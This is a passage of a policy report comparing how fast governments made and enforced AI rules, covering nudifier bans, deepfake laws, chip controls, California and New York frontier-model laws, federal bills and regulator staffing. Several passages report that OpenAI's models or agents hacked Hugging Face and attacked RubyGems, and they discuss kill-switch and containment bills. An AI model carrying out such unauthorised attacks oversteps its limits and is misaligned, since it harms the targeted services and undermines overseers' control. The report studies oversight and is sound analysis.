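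The reporters also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most of the sites relied on checkboxes or pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. The reporters used a synthetic face to avoid violating anyone's privacy, so the test could not prove that a site would break the law with a real photograph. They suggest that regulators may need to test with real images that volunteers donate.

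One day is too short to judge a ban, but the providers had known the date for more than four months, and nearly all the leading ones reached it without a visible change. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is also inviting comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for applying the ban, so companies had to comply before a final version was available. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, and Austria had not yet named its authority on the first day, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026).

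Regulators can compare future results with those of an earlier audit. In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found results for 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

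That number covers more than existing deepfakes. Shultz and colleagues confirmed that sites were hosting manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also linked 22 members to "gateway" pages, which placed a member's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier. Other results were old search entries for pages that might never have contained an image. The figure for hosted images is therefore the best measure of existing deepfakes, while the gateway figure shows how many members appear on pages that invite people to make new ones. Repeating the search in a year could show whether either figure has fallen, but it would miss images that people share privately.

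### Clear victims and few defenders

All four rules passed with little resistance, because the victims were easy to identify and hardly anyone wanted to defend the people who had harmed them, such as students who made fake nude images of classmates. A rule on chatbots' training data, by contrast, pits authors against AI companies. The four rules also required little of most legitimate firms. A bank that already needed consent for a recorded call now needs it for a call that uses an AI-generated voice, and a company that sells photo-editing software can usually block nudity without losing many customers.

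Existing laws also made the new rules easier to draft. The FCC extended a law on recorded calls, and South Korea widened an offence it already had. According to IAPP, nearly every US state had some criminal law on deepfakes before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In the EU, the GDPR already made sexual deepfakes of identifiable people unlawful, according to Shultz and colleagues. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also notes that other laws covered the conduct before the AI Act did. Legislators could therefore agree that the conduct was wrong and argue only about who should prevent it.

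That question drew opposition once it affected companies that make general tools. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology, arguing that it was unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and condemns nudify apps, thought the company was probably right because the law was so broad that it restricted lawful speech. Civil liberties groups objected similarly to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since people could use false requests to have lawful material removed and 48 hours leaves a platform little time to check. These problems are real, and passing a broadly worded rule quickly makes them worse. The EU's text avoids part of Minnesota's problem by accepting reasonable safeguards, though companies will have to wait for guidelines or court cases to learn what is reasonable.

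### Anonymous users, small sites and home computers

The rules most affect large companies with known addresses, but much of the abuse happens elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues found that most sites in their audit were small, and that many were registered or hosted outside the EU. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties, including the risk assessments that X had to write, do not apply to sites that small. Many operators are also anonymous, so a victim who wants to use the GDPR may not know whom to sue.

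Regulators can try to reach such sites through the larger companies they depend on. Nudifiers need search engines and app stores to find customers, and Mantzarlis found that they still used services from Cloudflare and Google. The platform behind one site was advertising on Meta. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent their services from spreading nudifiers. Shultz and colleagues would also put duties on payment providers, hosting companies and the registrars that sell web addresses.

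These chokepoints are weaker than the one for AI chips, because a site can easily change its host or address. Even after authorities seized the address of one deepfake site, CFAKE, in June 2026, Google still returned results from it almost four months later for the names of ten members of the European Parliament. The results no longer led to the images, but they still associated the members' names with them.

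At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model from Alibaba, which people can also run on their own computers without using such a site.

Under the EU's ban, Köver explains, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model is treated as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. This is stricter than the EU's guidelines for general-purpose models, under which a small modification usually brings no duties. The rule also spares the original developer liability for every later alteration, a burden that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had feared would crush open research. But the authorities still have to find the person who made the change. If that person uses the altered model only at home, nobody else may know of it until a picture reaches the victim.

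## Why some rules came quickly and others stalled

China's Interim Measures took 222 days and the US order on two Claude models took three days, but fast rules like these are weak evidence of how governments usually act. Rules that pass have a known date and law firms write about them, while ministries rarely announce that they have dropped a draft. Counting only the rules that passed can therefore make almost any government look fast.

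Failures to pass AI bills are better documented in the US Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law at the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The fast cases therefore need to be compared with rules that came late, failed or did not last.

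### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It told federal agencies to write guidance on many subjects. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

Congress had not voted on the order, so President Trump could cancel it alone, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp shift from managing the risks of AI to winning a race against China.

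Some of Biden's policy survived. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California later used the same threshold in its own law. The Trump administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, but renamed it CAISI.

### State laws in California and New York

California's legislature passed a stricter measure, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill covered models that cost more than US$100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests. It would also have made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, after legislators had removed a proposed state division for frontier models.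 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He argued that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing, but rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

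Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe what a good one must contain. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

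The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". It also listed changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents since the committee first approved the bill:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" from US$100 million to US$500 million.
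- They cut the maximum penalty from US$10 million to US$1 million.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The law covers misuse unevenly. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help from a model with a chemical or biological weapon. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step seems to fall outside the definition.

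New York's legislature passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, who objected that the text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", signed it on 19 December only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

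New York's rewritten RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power, so its extra duties apply to fewer firms. But the act also lets a new state office write further rules, which California's law mostly avoids.

### A Congress with three bills and no law

The main federal effort of 2026 began in early June with a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

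On 23 July the two representatives introduced the part on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject, but the bill was not yet law.

By early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

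- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. It has one Republican sponsor.

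All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Keeping those state laws removes one cause of the dispute over the June draft, but the bills may lose support from companies that want a single national rule.

The White House preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September it announced an accord, and the vice president praised working with AI firms instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a report that officials and company leaders agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, including one for hiring external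 safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If they comply, they will have auditors three years before California's abandoned deadline, but the accord isn't binding, so they can stop at any time.

### China's general AI law

China has also been slow when it has tried to write a statute. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan on 31 May 2023, while officials were still finishing the Interim Measures. Several departments must help draft such a law, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must then read it more than once. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought at the time that the government's interest in AI might make the process much faster than usual. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences,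 a state research body, published a model text that August, but the law is still unfinished three and a half years after it entered the plan.

### Fast and slow cases side by side

The table orders the cases by how long each rule took. The count starts at ChatGPT's release for general AI rules and at a more specific event for the others, such as the fake Biden calls or the first letter to Nvidia.

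| Case | Legal instrument | Prior authority | Whom it addresses | Main motive | Reused text? | Time to rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on two Claude models | Letter | 2018 statute | One firm | Security | No | 3 days | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| US ruling on cloned voices | Agency ruling | 1991 statute | All automated callers | Fraud, elections | Yes | 18 days | None |
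| US chip rule of 2022 | Agency rule | 2018 statute | A few chip and equipment makers | Security | Partly, from letters to firms | 42 days | Tightened in 2023, partly eased in 2026 |
| South Korean deepfake law | Statute | None needed | Individuals | Sexual abuse | Yes, a 2020 offence | 50 days | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Ministerial rule | Four statutes | Over 1,200 services by 2026 | Content control | Yes | 7 months | Softened before adoption |
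| EU ban on nudifiers | Statute | None needed | Providers and some users | Sexual abuse | Added to a pending bill | 7 months | None |
| Biden's order | Executive order | 1950 statute | A few developers, federal agencies | Safety, security | Mostly new | 11 months | Revoked within 15 months |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Statute | None needed | Platforms and individuals | Sexual abuse | Yes, state offences | 19 months | None |
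| EU chapter on general-purpose models | Statute | None needed | A few dozen developers | Safety, copyright | Added to a pending bill | 20 months | Start dates kept |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | None needed | A few developers | Catastrophic risk | Yes, firms' own commitments | 34 months | Narrowed before adoption |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | None needed | A few developers | Catastrophic risk | Yes, from SB 53 | 37 months | Narrowed 98 days after signing |
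| California's SB 1047 | State bill | None needed | A few developers | Catastrophic risk | Mostly new | None | Vetoed at 22 months |
| Three federal bills of 2026 | Bills and a draft | None needed | A few developers | Catastrophic risk, security | Partly, from state laws | None after 48 months | Not applicable |
| China's general AI law | Planned statute | None needed | Not settled | Development, security | Not settled | None after 48 months | Not applicable |

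### Existing powers and chokepoints

Delegated power is the explanation that best fits the table. Seven of the fourteen cases produced a binding text within a year, and in five of those seven, an agency, a group of ministries or a president used authority that a legislature had already granted. All seven slower cases needed a new statute.

China offers the cleanest comparison, because the same government, dealing with the same technology in the same years, finished the ministries' rule but not the general law. The general law covers far more, though, which explains some of the difference.

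Legislatures can also act quickly, as South Korea's and the EU's did against sexual deepfakes. No one defended the deepfakes, and both legislatures had an existing text to amend.

Agencies can also be slow to use powers they already have. BIS took more than three years to act on the renting of advanced chips abroad, and it did so by limiting chip sales, which it could have done from the start.

Whether there is a chokepoint explains much less about how long a rule took. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, but Congress has not passed it. South Korea's law took 50 days, even though it applies to anyone with a phone.

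A chokepoint may even delay legislation. If Stigler was right about lobbying, a bill aimed at five rich companies should meet stronger resistance than one aimed at thousands of anonymous offenders, and the campaign against SB 1047 fits that prediction. Chokepoints matter more once a rule exists, since Anthropic could obey within hours while nudifier sites carried on as before.

### Security fears and scandals

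In the US cases, it is hard to separate the effect of security motives from that of delegated power. Officials who can give a security reason may also skip prior public comment. Security fears did not help bills that needed a vote, such as SB 1047 and the federal proposals, which also concern weapons and cyberattacks but have not become law.

The evidence on content control comes only from China. Its government probably had so many rules ready to adapt because it feared losing control over public discussion, but it has not hurried to pass a general AI law.

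Several of the fast rules, including those on cloned voices and sexual deepfakes, followed scandals. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 is a harder test of whether a scandal leads to fast rules. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

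Another representative, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee consider the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. More than four months after the disclosure, none of these bills had become law.

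South Korea's National Assembly took 30 days to legislate, with a president who wanted action and offenders who had no lobby. The American scandal led to bills just as quickly, but their passage depended on a president who did not want them and legislators who disagreed about their contents.

### Ready drafts and industry consent

Legislatures that moved fast nearly always had an existing text to work from. The EU added its chapter on general-purpose models to the 2021 bill, and its ban on nudifiers to the Digital Omnibus. But having a draft is not enough. The federal draft of June 2026 was so similar to California's and New York's laws that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* could compare their definitions clause by clause, yet Congress has still not voted on any version.

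Attaching a rule to a bill with a deadline helps it pass quickly. The EU had to finish the Omnibus before the high-risk duties took effect in August 2026, so a ban attached to it could not easily be delayed. In December 2025, Congress likewise passed provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI inside the annual defence bill. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the parties disagreed that month on broader frameworks for online harms, partly over whether federal law should override state law. The three AI proposals of 2026 have no such deadline.

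California's experience seems to support the explanation that AI rules pass more easily when industry consents. Large companies fought SB 1047 and it failed, whereas Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 wrote into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. But tech companies were still quietly resisting the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and several business groups opposed it to the end.

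Other cases contradict this explanation more directly. Anthropic objected to the fastest order, and the chip controls went against Nvidia's commercial interest. Companies' consent did not help in Congress either. According to a report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September 2026, urging them to "act now". A few days later Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

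A company can ask for a law in general and still oppose each specific proposal. Firms' willingness to accept a rule probably affects its content more than its date. Industry objections seem to have softened China's Interim Measures and shortened the review period in the US executive order of June 2026.

The best-supported conclusion is that rules come quickly when a single body wants them and can make them alone, or when legislators extend a law against conduct that nobody defends. But fourteen cases are too few to reliably separate six explanations that tend to apply to the same cases. Nine of the fourteen are American, and all are well known enough to have attracted lawyers and journalists. One more fast statute on a contested subject would weaken the conclusion considerably, for example if the SAFE AI Act passed in January.

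### Speed against durability

A government can undo an executive act as easily as it issued it. The Commerce Department's order on the Claude models lasted 18 days, and the diffusion rule on chips never took full effect. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and, sixteen months later, signed one on advanced models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the new order as another sharp turn. A company that spends money complying with such an order may find the work useless after the next election.

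Federal statutes are harder to remove, because Congress has to pass a new one. State statutes have less protection. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's and New York's laws could face similar challenges, and Congress could override them.

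The trade-off is only a tendency, however. The chip rule of October 2022 is an executive act, yet its core has lasted four years and survived a change of president, probably because both parties wanted to limit China's access to chips. China's Interim Measures are still in force after three years. EU legislators, by contrast, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied. How long a rule lasts depends on whether the people who can undo it want to keep it, and an executive act leaves that decision to fewer people.

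Durable laws can also make fast action possible. BIS could send Anthropic a binding letter within three days because Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act eight years earlier, and the FCC acted in 18 days under a 1991 statute. A legislature that wants regulators to respond quickly to a future danger therefore has to grant the power in advance, when it knows less about how officials will use it.

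The SAFE AI Act tries to do this. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. In the meantime, the secretary could use the emergency power as the June letter was used, before anyone had written standards for it.

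### Whether waiting produces better rules

The EU's experience is a good argument for patience. If it had adopted the AI Act within a year of the Commission's proposal, the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to reopen it when ChatGPT appeared. New York's governor signed a law that needed a rewrite within months. Rinehart warns that poorly conceived state laws like this could leave everyone worse off than no new law.

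Regulating early is less risky when regulators can fix the rules later. BIS wrote a flawed threshold into its 2022 chip rule and replaced it a year later, after some A800 chips had been sold to China. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent checks on AI developers, goes further in a statement that Capitol Releases published with the FRONTIER Act. Freedman thinks attempts to write perfect, permanent rules will fail, and would rely on a market of independent verifiers. The verifiers, rather than legislators, would then have to keep up with AI, which would require both skill and independence from the firms that pay them.

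California considered the same problem twice in a year, which tested the value of waiting. The result gives Rinehart limited support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models, but SB 53 also applies only to models above a computing-power threshold, and its heaviest duties fall only on firms with more than US$500 million in revenue. According to Transformer, the expert group's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had rejected, though the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. Its report still gave legislators a shared basis for a new bill. But the late cuts that the Assembly committee listed were concessions to opponents, so the extra year gave companies more time to lobby while the state learned.

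One of those cuts mattered within a year, when Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was reported hurt in the hack, so the law probably did not require a report under that heading. The federal draft published a month before the hack had no such condition, but it was not in force.

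## Staff, technical access and checks after a rule is made

A few officials can write a rule in weeks, but checking that companies obey it requires inspectors, money, technical expertise and access to the chips or models. Governments have built these up much more slowly. BIS, the US export control bureau, issued its first chip rule 42 days after its letter to Nvidia in 2022. Almost four years later, the head of BIS told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

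### How many people do the checking

When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. The Office took about two years to reach that size. Roughly half of the staff work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, which had 71 people in total in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that month, so the units have little more than two people per company. They also have other work, since the Office now supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

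The European Commission expects to add about 40 people to the two units during 2027, but may postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the EU budget. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), sets out one-year contracts that can be extended to six years at most. Since the Commission has five years to impose a fine, some of these people could have to leave before a long case ends.

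With 40 more people, the units would have about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. Both figures are judgments by people who want stronger supervision, and nobody has published a measurement of the workload to check them against.

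BIS is larger but has a much wider job. It controls exports of everything with both civilian and military uses, and runs the investigations behind US tariffs on steel, cars and other goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, 52 of them vacant, up from 403 funded positions in 2013. More than half of the extra positions went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in US supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. The unit that reviews licence applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over that period, BIS also took over control of some firearms exports from the State Department and greatly tightened its controls on Russia and China.

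BIS can check a foreign buyer before it grants a licence, or visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. Both checks are easier with an official nearby, and BIS has 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the July testimony by the head of BIS. Kessler asked Congress to pay for 65 and to raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The second request would slightly more than double the unit, which he argued should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even if Congress agrees, the extra staff will arrive more than four years after the first chip rule.

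GAO found that BIS did not know how many people it would need. Unlike an official asking for money, GAO had no reason to stress shortages. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017. By the time GAO asked, the employees who had worked on the plan had left.

More staff would not solve every problem at BIS. Its penalties rose from US$16 million in 2024 to US$324 million in 2025, much faster than its staff grew, which suggests that leadership and the choice of cases also matter. A few cases can dominate such totals, though. One recent settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was for US$252 million. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) describes claims by former Commerce officials that superiors in the department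 failed to act on evidence of smuggling that agents had found.

### Money and expertise

The budgets below cover different years and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Body | What it must oversee | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models and some AI systems | More than 140 in 2026, with 71 in the enforcement units | €46.5 million in a 2025 comparison |
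| BIS enforcement unit | Breaches of all the export controls that BIS administers | 299 positions in 2026 | US$122 million in 2026 |
| BIS as a whole | Export licences, enforcement, tariff investigations, foreign technology in supply chains | 585 positions in 2024 | US$235 million in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing, with no AI law to enforce | About 250 in August 2025, of whom 90 were technical | £100 million at its start |

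The figures for the UK institute and the AI Office's budget come from Transformer, and the total for BIS comes from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The administration has asked Congress to raise that total to US$450 million.

Britain's institute, set up in 2023, started with more than twice the AI Office's money, and by August 2025 it had twice as many people. Transformer gives several reasons for the difference. The institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and its recruitment takes months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The AI Office's advertised salaries ran from about US$55,000 to US$120,000, with little tax to pay. Leading AI companies offer some technical staff packages worth more than a million dollars a year.

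Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. It has also set up a panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting around the time the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The recruitment notice for 2027 gives a good idea of the expertise a regulator needs. It lists jobs for people who can try to make a model misbehave, judge how much it would help an attacker, or protect its weights from theft. It also lists jobs for specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lawyers with experience of investigations, and paralegals to keep track of evidence and deadlines. The regulator needs legal staff because engineers who find that a model is dangerous cannot alone turn that finding into a decision that would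 survive in court.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the US National Security Agency (NSA) the only federal body with the skills and staff to test the strongest models. This may be an overstatement, because the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But no civilian regulator of AI comes close to matching the NSA, which has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and some of the most advanced hacking and code-breaking tools in the world.

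### Who can test the strongest models

Regulators can assess a company's paperwork without using its model, but someone has to test the model to learn whether it will help with a cyberattack. A government can get access to a model through a legal right or with the developer's consent.

The European Commission has had a legal right of access to AI models since 2 August 2026, but officials want to try persuasion first. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission document, calls informal compliance talks "a first tool of choice". By early December, the Commission had sent formal requests for information but had not announced any formal demand for access to a model.

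The EU's own testing began with access that companies gave voluntarily. Cornelißen reports that in September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Anthropic had already offered the agency access to its Mythos model before August, while the Commission could not yet compel it to. The approaching deadline may still have encouraged the offer, since a company loses little by offering access that a regulator will soon be able to demand.

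The UK institute has no comparable law behind it, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Developers have let it test leading models, including the safeguards on Fable 5 before its release. But they can set conditions on a test or refuse the next one. Testers who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, which is a weakness even if it has never changed a finding.

US testing under the executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary in form. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was discussing tests with developers (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). The agency wanted access to "all" models, but Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

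The NSA seems to have more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei writes that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell what standard the NSA applies or whether it treats companies equally. The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it has its own uses for the abilities it examines.

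Under this informal system, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they might be able to with enough computing power. Officials feared that China could steal the work, so the administration asked the companies to pause it. Their disclosure gave the government months of warning and led the NSA to publish guidance on stronger encryption. But VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused, which is a serious gap in the system if the research was as dangerous as officials believed.

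Some proposals would strengthen testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the call is not binding. Congress would have to pass the SAFE AI Act before its government evaluators could start work. The outside auditors under the White House accord could start within weeks, but a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it.

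### What regulators know only because companies told them

Much of what the AI Office knows comes from the developers it supervises. They calculate whether their models have crossed the computing threshold for systemic risk, test how dangerous the models are, and decide when an incident is serious enough to report. Chinese providers also test their own chatbots against the national standard before they apply for a filing, and California's legislators dropped the independent audits that would have checked developers' claims.

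In November 2026 Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA asked EU leaders to change this, in an open letter that Uuk summarises. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify what developers declare about, for example, computing power and test results.

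These two checks would take quite different resources. Officials could check a claim about computing power much as in an ordinary audit, by comparing it with the number of chips a developer used, the length of the training run and the electricity or cloud bills. Checking a test result would require the same version of the model and specialists who could repeat the test with equally good tools and enough time. A hurried test could make a dangerous model look safe because the testers had failed to find the right way to prompt it.

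Self-reporting can work when regulators can check it against outside records, as tax offices can check returns against records from employers and banks. The AI Office has few such records, and several incidents in 2026 came to light without a regulator's help.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for a late report.

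In May, OpenAI's agents carried out a different attack, on RubyGems, a service that distributes shared computer code. Researchers published an account of it in September, about four months later according to Cornelißen's timeline.

The Commission has opened three ways to report problems without going through the developer. Members of the public can complain to the AI Office, companies that build on a model can report its developer, and people who work with a developer can report violations in confidence. These should help most with failures that someone outside management can see. They will probably be less useful for detecting misuse, because fraud victims rarely know which model the fraudster used, and the evidence is usually in the developer's records of what customers typed.

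Export controls also rely on companies, because sellers have to find out who their customers are. GAO also found problems with the government's checks on licence applications. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review these alongside BIS, but they could not easily see all the relevant information, which BIS kept in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials at these departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. The complaint has mattered more since January 2026, when BIS began to rely on conditions to make sales of H200 chips to China safe.

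Sellers need guidance to do this work well. In *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis from November, Powers (2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Larger penalties should make exporters more careful, but small distributors also need to be taught how to recognise a front company.

### National authorities in the EU

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rest of the AI Act. They can request documents, examine systems and impose fines. Each member state had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states by March 2026.

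A country without a contact point may still have chosen an authority but not completed the paperwork. However, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes national officials who were struggling that month with limited capacity and with coordination among their own regulators.

The delay in naming national authorities has done less harm than it could have, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules that would have given them most of their work. The delay matters more for the nudifier ban, which took effect before Austria, for example, had named its authority. A company could face an active authority in one country and none in another. Lawfare notes that the EU had this problem with the GDPR, because some of the 27 national data protection authorities lacked resources and applied the law inconsistently.

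### Whether capacity catches up

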